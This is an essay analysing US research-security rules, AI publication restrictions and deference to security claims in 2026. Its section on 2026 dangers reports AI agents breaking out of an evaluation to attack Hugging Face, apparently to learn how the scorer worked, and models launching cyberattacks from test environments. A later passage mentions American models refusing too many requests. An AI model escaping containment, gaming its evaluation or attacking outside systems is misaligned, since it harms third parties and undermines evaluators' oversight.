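On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions, and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. The Department of War (2026) told the universities to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled work had been exposed, end "problematic" partnerships and report by 31 August. Their eligibility for future federal research funding depended on compliance.

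The department did not name the universities, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (*Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The undersecretary responsible, Emil Michael, said he was protecting taxpayer-funded research from theft and had "zero tolerance" for partnerships that compromised national security.

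Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said most of the council's members had already moved away from listed partners, and she feared the government would hold universities liable for partnerships that began before the list existed. She also resented the suggestion that universities were poor partners on security, since her council had helped create the list.

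On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 had complied, with more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were "precautionary terminations involving entities not specifically identified on the list", according to the release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026) reprinted. The Pentagon did not say how many were precautionary, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) found no breakdown in the main news reports and no sign that any of the 30 would lose funding. A single action might have ended an active laboratory partnership or an agreement nobody had used for years.

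The statute prohibits the Pentagon from funding certain joint research. The August order also covered financial ties and threatened federal funding generally. The notifications are not public, so outsiders cannot see what authority the Pentagon cited for these additions. The universities' precautionary terminations then went beyond the list, which is over-compliance unless they found a separate legal problem in each case. The Pentagon encouraged this by praising seven universities for taking "bold, self-initiated steps" instead of "settling for minimum compliance".

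The guidance to individual researchers widens in a similar way. The statute concerns employees of listed institutions. In its introduction to the list, the Pentagon warns against collaborating with anyone "affiliated" with one. The University of Illinois also urges "extreme caution" over informal collaborations, data sharing and visiting scholars. The Pentagon's guide for reviewing grant proposals is milder, telling reviewers that co-authorship alone is not sufficient cause to deny funding. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) dates that guide to March. A cautious researcher who reads both the introduction and the guide will probably still avoid co-authors affiliated with listed institutions.

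### Does joint research help China's military?

Republicans on a House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party have made the fullest public case for these rules. They found 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. More than half involved organisations affiliated with China's defence research and industry, according to The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025). The subjects included hypersonics, semiconductors and AI. The roughly 700 grants behind the papers were worth more than $2.5 billion in total, which is not a measure of how much money reached China.

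These numbers show that the Pentagon often funded research involving institutions that other parts of the government had flagged, which makes it hard to call the funding ban baseless. They do not show whether the Chinese military learned anything from the collaborations that it could not have learned from the published papers. Some Defense Department officials argued to the committee that research should stay open as long as it was "neither controlled nor classified".

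The criminal cases behind the list also support the Corson panel's findings more than they support a case against open science. Military Times described the alleged recruitment of spies through a purported institute at Ocean University of China, the illegal export of anti-submarine technology to Northwestern Polytechnical University, and a Harvard professor who lied about his ties to a Chinese university. Espionage, smuggling and lying were already punishable without a list of forbidden partners. The Chinese university in the Harvard case was not on the 2023 list.

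The better argument for restricting partnerships is that long collaboration may teach know-how that papers leave out. If so, officials have a reason to control partnerships while leaving papers unrestricted. This argument supports limits on visitors and shared laboratories in fields close to weapons, but gives much less support to a warning about every affiliated co-author.

### A conference bans papers for four days

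The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main places where AI researchers publish. In March 2026 its organisers announced that American law prevented them from accepting papers from sanctioned institutions. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) quotes the policy as covering "US sanctions and trade restrictions". The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that the change effectively excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

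Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the organisers backed down four days after the apparent ban emerged, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). They apologised, blamed a "miscommunication" with their lawyers and said the rule applied only to those on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which they described as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, counts 873 Chinese entities on that list, so the narrower rule may still exclude some Chinese authors.

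The original rule was over-compliance, since no official is reported to have asked for it and the organisers themselves say it was a mistake. Even the corrected version may be stricter than necessary, because sanctions law has an exemption for publications. The organisers corrected the rule quickly because the excluded researchers were numerous and organised, and the conference needed their papers and reviewing. Universities do not have comparable leverage over the Pentagon.

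The reaction in China outlasted the ban. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding scholars to attend the 2026 conference and said it would not count papers accepted there as representative work in its evaluations. In April, The Wire China reported that the fallout had persisted after the apology and that some Chinese scientists had declined to help oversee paper review. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, according to NeurIPS (2026). The share of papers from Chinese institutions will be a first indication of how widely researchers followed the boycott.

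### What companies keep to themselves

Commercial secrecy also limits AI publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the design and training methods of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

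When a company gives both commercial and safety reasons for restricting publication, outsiders cannot tell how much safety influenced the decision, though the form of the restriction gives some indication. A fixed six-month delay suits a company that wants a head start on a product. It is less suited to a dangerous result, unless someone uses the delay to prepare a defence. A policy based on danger would hold some papers back indefinitely and release most of the others at once.

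### China's limits on its own researchers

Chinese regulators barred two executives of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country while reviewing the company's $2 billion sale to Meta, according to The News International's *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities*. This was a dispute over one sale and does not by itself establish a general travel ban on AI researchers. But it is a more direct restriction than the loss of a Pentagon grant, which leaves an American academic free to travel and seek other funding.

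China has also restricted what foreigners can read. It began reviewing major exports of data in autumn 2022. In April 2023 its main academic database cut off 1,600 institutional users outside the mainland from some of its holdings, according to JASON. JASON concluded that such restrictions may severely limit what Americans gain from working with Chinese institutions. If so, the United States now loses less by ending a partnership than it once did. The boycott of NeurIPS, by contrast, penalizes Chinese scientists who want to publish there.

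### Which effects has anyone measured?

Few figures show how security rules have affected universities, and the best of them concern students. JASON shows that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell steeply after 2020 and had not recovered by the time of its report, although the total from all countries had. It suggests that Chinese students may feel less welcome, that visas are harder to get and that Beijing now prefers to train them at home. Security rules could have contributed to the first two, but the figures cannot separate their effect from that of the pandemic or Chinese policy.

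The claim that restrictions drive talent away and slow discovery therefore still rests mostly on expert judgment, as it did when the Corson panel made it. Researchers could test it by comparing, over time, the output of research groups that lost a partner with that of similar groups that did not. The more than 80 terminations of 2026 would make a good sample if the Pentagon or the universities identified them.

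The benefits are no better documented. The Pentagon has not published a case in which ending a partnership kept something from a foreign military. The National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) reports that Jason Day, a Pentagon official, told a workshop there was an urgent need to understand the impact of research security policies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) examined how the department protects academic research from foreign influence, but it contains classified information, so the public can see a redacted copy at most.

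## Why defer to security and catastrophic-risk claims at all?

Supporters of restrictions can concede that nobody has measured the benefits well and still argue for them. They argue mainly that nobody can undo a publication, that officials hold evidence they cannot show in public, that generalist judges and legislators assess technical danger poorly, and that waiting for proof is also risky when the possible loss is very large. Each argument is a reason to accept a restriction before outsiders have checked the evidence for it, but each rests on premises that fit some restrictions much better than others.

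### The danger in 2026

Events in 2026 made these arguments easier to believe. Leicht lists several in *Locked Down*, an essay written just after the White House declined to publish its framework for frontier models. He writes that an internal OpenAI model, without instruction, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also writes that Anthropic's best systems can undermine critical infrastructure and launched cyberattacks from inside the testing environments of Britain's AI Security Institute. He expects the next dangers in biology, and today's frontier abilities to reach open models on consumer hardware unless someone intervenes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call AI superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. They estimate that its abilities double every seven months in software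 and every five months in cybersecurity.

The danger is real. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Because the attack started inside OpenAI's own evaluation, a ban on papers or open weights would not have prevented it, but better containment might have.

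The incidents therefore support controls on laboratories more directly than controls on what people may read. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. A company can protect its model weights from theft without stopping anyone from publishing a paper.

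### From guarding weights to banning research

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a nonproliferation policy for AI modelled on that for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track AI chips, protect weights from theft and have developers build safeguards into their models, mainly to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors.

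The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers AI likely to cause human extinction on its present course, wants much tighter restrictions. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². President Biden's 2023 order only required a report, and only for runs a hundred times larger than the treaty's limit.

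The treaty would also restrict research that materially advances progress toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This includes better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would divide such research into "controlled" work, which researchers could do under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which governments would have to prevent. Governments could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Officials might check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors in some organisations.

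Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they support it here because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Officials who limited only computing power would have to keep lowering the threshold and would eventually be monitoring consumer computers. They think restricting a few thousand or tens of thousands of specialists would be less intrusive.

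If the estimate is right, a restriction on computing power has to expand to stay as effective as it was at first. That expansion would not be a ratchet, but it would depend on someone continuing to measure algorithmic progress honestly.

Under the draft treaty's unusually specific emergency rule, the technical body's head could immediately change the thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Once approved, it would be much harder to reverse, because the treaty has unlimited duration and both governments must agree to loosen it. Either could therefore keep a research ban in place after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. They provide for a review conference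 every three years, but only the Council could amend the treaty. They also suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe, but leave the details open.

### Nobody can undo a publication

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave this argument much of its vocabulary. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can be enough for a skilled reader, and sometimes so can a demonstration that something is possible. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which someone points out which of many public facts is the most useful for doing harm. This is a good answer to the common objection that restricting information that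 is already public is pointless.

It seems reasonable for officials to delay a paper when in doubt, because they can still release it later but cannot take it back once it is published. This argument holds only if the information would make a real difference to an attacker and nobody else is about to publish it.

Both held in the best historical example, which Mark and Scher take from early atomic research. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Withholding that one result may have changed the course of the German programme. There was one obvious enemy, few people could make the measurement, and the physicists chose secrecy themselves. Most of the underlying science had appeared openly over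 the preceding decades.

AI algorithms usually fit this pattern poorly, because several laboratories are looking for similar improvements and a delay may gain only a few months. The weights of a frontier model fit much better, because they are a specific file that is very expensive to reproduce.

Suppression can also backfire, Bostrom notes, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress it. He also says that he is cataloguing harms and not weighing them against the benefits of information. His paper can help a reviewer notice a hazard, but it does not show that restricting the information would do more good than harm.

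### Officials hold evidence they cannot show

Some evidence about risks is dangerous to publish. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. This is a good reason to classify the test of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. Private discussion may also be more honest. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate.

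But this only shows that officials should sometimes keep evidence from the public, not from everyone outside the agency. JASON's 2019 review of foreign influence on research shows the value of letting outsiders with security clearances examine the evidence. It confirmed a real problem, but it didn't confirm that everything officials had taken for theft was theft.

Independent testers could provide a similar check on claims about models. Conner asks whether the unpublished AI framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the access it needs to check American claims, and outsiders would have to rely even more on officials' word.

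### Generalists judge technical danger badly

People who can test models should decide whether a new way around a model's safeguards gives attackers anything they could not get from older models. Most judges and legislators can't do this testing, and they are also slow. Mark and Scher worry that even ordinary administrative procedure takes too long for AI. They look to aviation, drug and nuclear regulation, in which specialist agencies make companies demonstrate safety before a product reaches the public.

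This is a strong argument for deferring to specialists, but the person who imposes a restriction may not be one. The Commerce Secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic, reportedly giving little weight to the findings of the government's own testers. A judge who deferred to that decision would have been relying on the judgment of another generalist.

In *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), the legal scholar Robert Chesney separates deference on facts from deference on law or policy, and asks whether the executive has better information or expertise on the factual claim at issue. An agency can have excellent experts and still decide without consulting them.

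Expertise on one question also doesn't carry over to the others. An engineer who has tested a model may know whether it can break into a bank's computers but have no special ability to predict whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030 or whether it would kill everyone. Whether a given reduction in risk justifies stopping a university laboratory from publishing depends on how much people value the added safety and the lost research, and legislators are supposed to make that judgment.

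### Waiting for proof is itself a gamble

Governments often act only after a disaster. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a disaster may fail with an AI system more intelligent than people, because nobody may be able to correct the mistake.

Bostrom argued in 2011 that risks to humanity's whole future can deserve substantial concern even if they are unlikely and remote. In 2019 he set out the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. He defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more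 than a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everybody condemns, and no global authority can reliably stop states from doing the same.

Someone who accepts the hypothesis has a reason to want very strong policing and global governance before the dangerous invention arrives. But the hypothesis is unproven, and even if it is true, it doesn't identify the dangerous technology or show that a particular AI paper needs suppressing.

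Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues conclude that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that governments do not accept risks close to that high in other areas.

The usual way to assess such a claim is to compare expected losses. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, *r* the fraction of that probability the restriction would remove, and *L* the size of the loss. Let *C* be the restriction's ordinary cost, *q* the probability that it causes a disaster of its own, and *S* the size of that disaster. The restriction is worthwhile if

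*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *S*.

Estimates of *p* are guesswork, as critics often point out, but when *L* is enormous, disagreement among experts is not a reason to ignore the danger. Someone who gives equal weight to an expert who says 10% and an expert who says 0.01% ends up with an estimate of about 5%.

The more serious weakness is that supporters of restriction talk mostly about *p* and *L*, although much depends on *r*. Suppose a research ban would remove one hundredth of a 10% risk, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the surveillance needed to enforce the ban had a 0.1% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe, that added risk would cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, but they show that high stakes don't automatically favour restriction when restriction could also lead to disaster.

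Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what its makers intend. They are right to compare these risks, but the comparison fits awkwardly with their main argument. They doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence soon, so the tyranny they fear depends on an outcome they consider unlikely, while the treaty's monitoring would begin at once. Bostrom lists a related danger, that a trustworthy government may build a monitoring system that a much less trustworthy one inherits.

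While the probabilities remain in dispute, one option is to look for measures worth having whether or not the risks prove likely. Fist and colleagues, who are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, want any measure to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They also want it to impose little burden or be useful even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The June letter would fail the burden requirement, and Rasser (2026) uses the letter in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* to argue for options between inaction and a shutdown.

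### The resilience objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI away from most people. They argue that such a policy concentrates power in a few companies and governments, and makes everyone depend on those few never losing control of the technology. If attackers steal it from one of them, most defenders will have had little practice with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather assume that capable AI will spread, and work on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

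Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may take few resources to carry out and be nearly impossible to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders can eventually win, AI may be able to attack critical systems before anyone has hardened them.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and repair a flaw, so a restriction makes sense for as long as the repairs take. Executive Order 14409 partly takes this approach. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, it directs the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The June letter worked against that aim because it led defenders to lose access to the models too. In biology, no comparable repair is possible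 within a month, so there is a better case for restricting a few specific kinds of information for years. The resilience objection is therefore strong against long, general restrictions on hacking-capable models, but much weaker against withholding instructions for making a pathogen.

The worry about power applies in both fields. Leicht considers the security risks real and expects governments to tighten their control of AI whatever libertarians say. But he warns that trusting the process blindly could put intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" in control of frontier AI. He wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it.

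### How much deference, to whom and for how long

Because publication cannot be undone, a short delay is justified for a specific item, such as a set of weights or a working exploit. Whoever has to decide first, including the developer, should get this benefit of the doubt. Thirty days, the period in MIRI's emergency rule, is a reasonable limit because it gives others time to test whether the item adds anything to what attackers already have.

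Officials who have examined secret evidence deserve deference on facts that only an intelligence service could know, such as whether a foreign military is trying to steal a particular model. That deference should last until an independent reviewer with a security clearance can examine the evidence too, which should rarely take more than a few months.

The people to trust about what a model can do are those who tested it, whether or not they work for the government. But their results go out of date quickly. If models' cybersecurity abilities double every five months, a finding that one model is uniquely dangerous may no longer be true within a year.

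Officials have no special knowledge of the probability of extinction, so the size of the possible loss is no reason to defer to them. A large possible loss does justify requiring less proof before starting a narrow restriction that imposes little burden. But it can't determine how long the restriction should last, because years without a catastrophe never rule out a small chance of an enormous loss. Supporters of a long restriction therefore need to show, at regular intervals, that it is still reducing the danger.

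People easily neglect to re-examine a fear, even one that was sensible at first. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they thought Hitler might build an atomic bomb first, which Bostrom considers a reasonable fear given the information they had. Richard Feynman, one of the physicists, never regretted joining out of that fear, but he thought he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

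## By what steps does deference widen a restriction?

A restriction can widen even when every official involved is honest. If nobody outside an agency tests its claims of danger, ordinary incentives determine how far the restriction extends and how long it lasts. Seven mechanisms could widen controls on AI in this way, and the evidence for them is uneven. Court rulings, letters and official announcements show officials using vague terms, reusing old powers and withholding evidence, and universities and conference organisers restricting more than the rules require. The claim that fixed technical thresholds will come to cover more work rests on a forecast. The claims that officials restrict too much because they fear blame, or because they and large companies gain from the rules, are mostly inferred from incentives.

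### Broad terms and borrowed powers

Legislators can't list threats that don't exist yet, so they write security statutes in broad terms, and officials later apply those terms to something new. A court or committee that accepts the official's view of the danger then has little reason to object, because the statute excludes so little. The next official can cite the new use as a precedent. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic began this way, with Commerce applying the phrase "emerging and foundational technologies" to finished AI models, as the British defence think tank RUSI describes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

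A separate dispute shows how much the wording matters. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate the company a supply chain risk, which excludes its products from defence systems and contract work.

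The first statute applies where "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. In August a federal court in California held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. The second applies where "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington held, 2–1, that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation whatever the motive. Different judges heard the two cases, but the appeals court itself pointed to the first statute's narrower wording. The dispute concerned Pentagon purchasing rather than research publication, though export law uses equally broad phrases.

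The same case is the clearest AI example of officials reusing a power for another purpose. An agency often has no power designed for a new problem, and using an existing one is quicker than asking Congress for another. People who deferred to the agency on the old danger may not notice that the purpose has changed. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the second statute at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company openly building safety limits into its products.

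The Pentagon's motive for excluding Anthropic is disputed. In the preliminary ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the California judge found that Pentagon records cited the company's "hostile manner through the press", and inferred that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them. The appeals court instead found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic has challenged that decision.

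Officials can also reuse the justification. This summer the Justice Department cited national security in arguing that gas turbines at an xAI data centre should be allowed to keep running despite a pollution lawsuit. Lawyers writing in Mondaq noted that officials had used the same phrase to restrict one AI company and shield another.

Foreign investment review has a longer record. An American government committee, CFIUS, reviews foreign takeovers and can deny them approval on national security grounds. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) describes how reviews have become more frequent and broader as governments merge economic security with national security. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* (Capkun and Grazioli, 2024) documents a sharp rise in denials between 2008 and 2019, followed by lower corporate investment in the industries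 where takeovers were denied. The rise does not by itself show that the denials were excessive, because foreign buyers may also have made riskier bids during those years.

### Blame for harm, silence about lost discoveries

Officials may have to explain themselves to Congress if they allow a release that leads to an attack, but they will probably never hear about the discovery that a harmless paper would have led to if they hadn't blocked it. For example, a cyberattack using Fable 5 would have made headlines, but nobody can name any software flaws that foreign researchers would have found with it during the 18-day shutdown. Officials therefore have a reason to restrict at a lower probability of harm than the public interest requires, and if outsiders defer to their estimates, nobody corrects the bias.

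Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official imposes a restriction whenever the probability of harm, multiplied by the blame for allowing it, exceeds the loss the restriction causes. If the blame is 100 and the restriction causes a loss of 1, the official restricts at any probability above 1%. If society would lose only 10 from the harm, the right threshold is 10%. At a probability of 5%, the official restricts because the expected blame is 5, but society would lose 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Every restriction at a probability between 1% and 10% is therefore a mistake, even though the official estimated the probability correctly and acted consistently.

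The result holds only if the blame is larger than the loss. If the loss were 10,000, society should restrict at a probability of 0.01%, but the same official would wait until it reached 1%. Because an official can lose a job only once, however many people are harmed, fear of blame may lead officials to restrict moderate dangers too much and catastrophic ones too little. Supporters of strict AI controls can use the same model to argue that governments are doing too little.

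The evidence that officials who control AI think this way is indirect. In the release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, Pentagon officials in October praised universities that had ended foreign partnerships quickly and put any that fell short "on notice". They offered no praise for keeping a harmless partnership. Company executives make a similar calculation about the White House's voluntary review of new models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that executives have said skipping the review would be risky in case someone raised safety concerns afterwards.

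Officials do get blamed for excessive restriction when the harm it does is obvious. On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) told the administration in a letter that the government "cannot be passive" about dangerous AI, but also that its unpredictable approach was weakening American companies.

### Evidence that nobody can answer

If an official restricts a model without disclosing the evidence, the developer can't point out mistakes in it, and an uncorrected error can make the restriction broader than necessary. Secrecy also makes the restriction harder to lift, because outsiders who never learned what the danger was can't show that it has passed.

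The senators complained that Commerce had shut down Anthropic's models over an "undisclosed national security concern", which officials later described as a narrow way around the safeguards. They asked how a company could submit technical evidence, how quickly officials would decide and how it could appeal. They also asked what criteria officials would use to narrow or lift a restriction, and how they would distinguish a fault a developer can repair from a capability that is unacceptable in itself. If the developer can repair the fault, officials have an obvious point at which to lift the restriction.

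It is documented that officials withheld evidence in June, but it is only an inference that this made the restriction broader. Anthropic's engineers eventually met with Commerce officials, and the controls ended soon afterwards. A small laboratory might have waited much longer for a meeting.

Some of this secrecy has a serious justification. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that pre-release review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would naturally want to keep private. But secrecy can also reduce participation in a voluntary system. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry worry that companies the White House didn't brief will stay out because they know too little about the review.

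### Who gains from the rules

An agency with a larger remit can gain staff, money and influence, and a rule that is expensive to follow can protect large companies from smaller competitors. The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

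Industry can capture an agency without anyone being corrupt. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), capture often works through gaps in expertise, people moving between industry and government, and the power to set the agenda. An agency short of AI engineers may ask the largest developers which models are dangerous, and their answer will probably reflect the safeguards they can already afford. Outsiders who defer to the agency are then also deferring to those companies.

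The secret framework for reviewing AI models gave large companies better access. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed it to a selected group and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right objected in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", but accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

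It is much less clear that the large companies shaped the rules in their own favour. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that it exempts American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, so it will probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and may not affect Meta or SpaceX. It would be surprising for the three leading developers to have captured the process and still face a review that some of their competitors can avoid. They may still benefit from knowing the rules early, or from telling customers that the government has tested their models.

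*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, points out that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. There is even less direct evidence that security agencies expand AI controls to enlarge themselves.

### Staying well clear of the line

When people can't tell exactly what a rule forbids and the penalty is severe, they avoid things the rule allows. Ending one foreign partnership harms a university much less than losing its federal research money would, so the university may end the partnership without finding out whether it was permitted.

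The four-day ban on papers at the AI conference NeurIPS is well documented because the organisers explained their mistake. They said the conference handbook linked to a government sanctions tool that covered a "significantly broader" set of restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. The corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, still leaves room for caution because the organisers refuse papers from sanctioned parties and from anyone they reasonably believe is affiliated with one. Academics who run a conference can do little to investigate an author's employer, and rejecting a doubtful paper is safer for them than accepting it.

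Official pressure can have the same effect without any legal order. In February 2025 two Republican congressmen urged three Michigan universities to end their partnerships with Chinese universities, and all three agreed within months. Two of them, Eastern Michigan and Detroit Mercy, said their programmes involved only teaching from publicly available course content, with no research or technology transfer. One of Eastern Michigan's partnerships had no students enrolled, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Eastern Michigan University to cut ties with Chinese colleges amid lawmaker push*. The partnerships covered engineering and undergraduate courses rather than AI research, but the precautionary terminations that followed the Pentagon's 2026 audit fit the same pattern.

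Officials may then treat the extra caution as the new standard. The Pentagon has said it will keep assessing universities that retain "problematic" relationships. There is no public evidence yet that it will expect every university to match the ones it praised for doing more than the minimum. If it does, voluntary caution will have widened the rule.

Developers may also over-comply. In their letter, the senators described American AI companies as "overcorrecting" and wrote that the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July had to investigate using a Chinese model because American models refused too many requests. The letter doesn't establish whether those refusals came from fear of the government or from the developers' own safety policies.

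### A fixed threshold and cheaper computing

Like the processing limit in the November chip rule, a fixed threshold for training operations covers more as computing gets cheaper, because more developers can afford to exceed it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly this would happen. They projected that total AI computing power would grow about fourfold a year, then divided the part spent on training among models of different sizes, following the pattern in models from 2017 to 2023. When they wrote, about 30 public models had used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and two had used more than 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, they expected a median of 165 models above the lower threshold (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above the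 higher one (45 to 148), though these ranges are wide.

This is an extrapolation. Passing the threshold doesn't always bring a model under the law, for example because some developers will offer their models only in other countries. Regulators can also raise or lower the threshold. In the United States, the mechanism never had time to take effect because the government abandoned both of its 10²⁶ rules in 2025.

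Whether the growth would be excessive depends on the danger the rule is meant to address. If any model above 10²⁶ operations could help someone make a weapon, the 81st would be as dangerous as the first, and the rule should cover both. But if the concern is the danger a new model adds to that of models already available, the 81st probably adds little. More efficient training can also keep capable models below a fixed threshold, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues.

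One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expected a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest run to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth through 2028. The White House framework's reported "state-of-the-art" standard also moves with the frontier, but companies and officials may disagree about which models meet it. A moving threshold would also stop covering older models that might be just as dangerous as before.

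In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended covering developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities now depend on the surrounding software and computing power as well as the model. The number of covered developers will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, but a covered developer's harmless models might also need review.

### How restrictions accumulate without bad faith

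These mechanisms mostly explain why officials add or extend restrictions, but whether restrictions accumulate also depends on how often officials remove them. The economist Robert Higgs argued that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis. His theory has serious critics, and restrictions can accumulate even when there is no crisis and no one wants more power.

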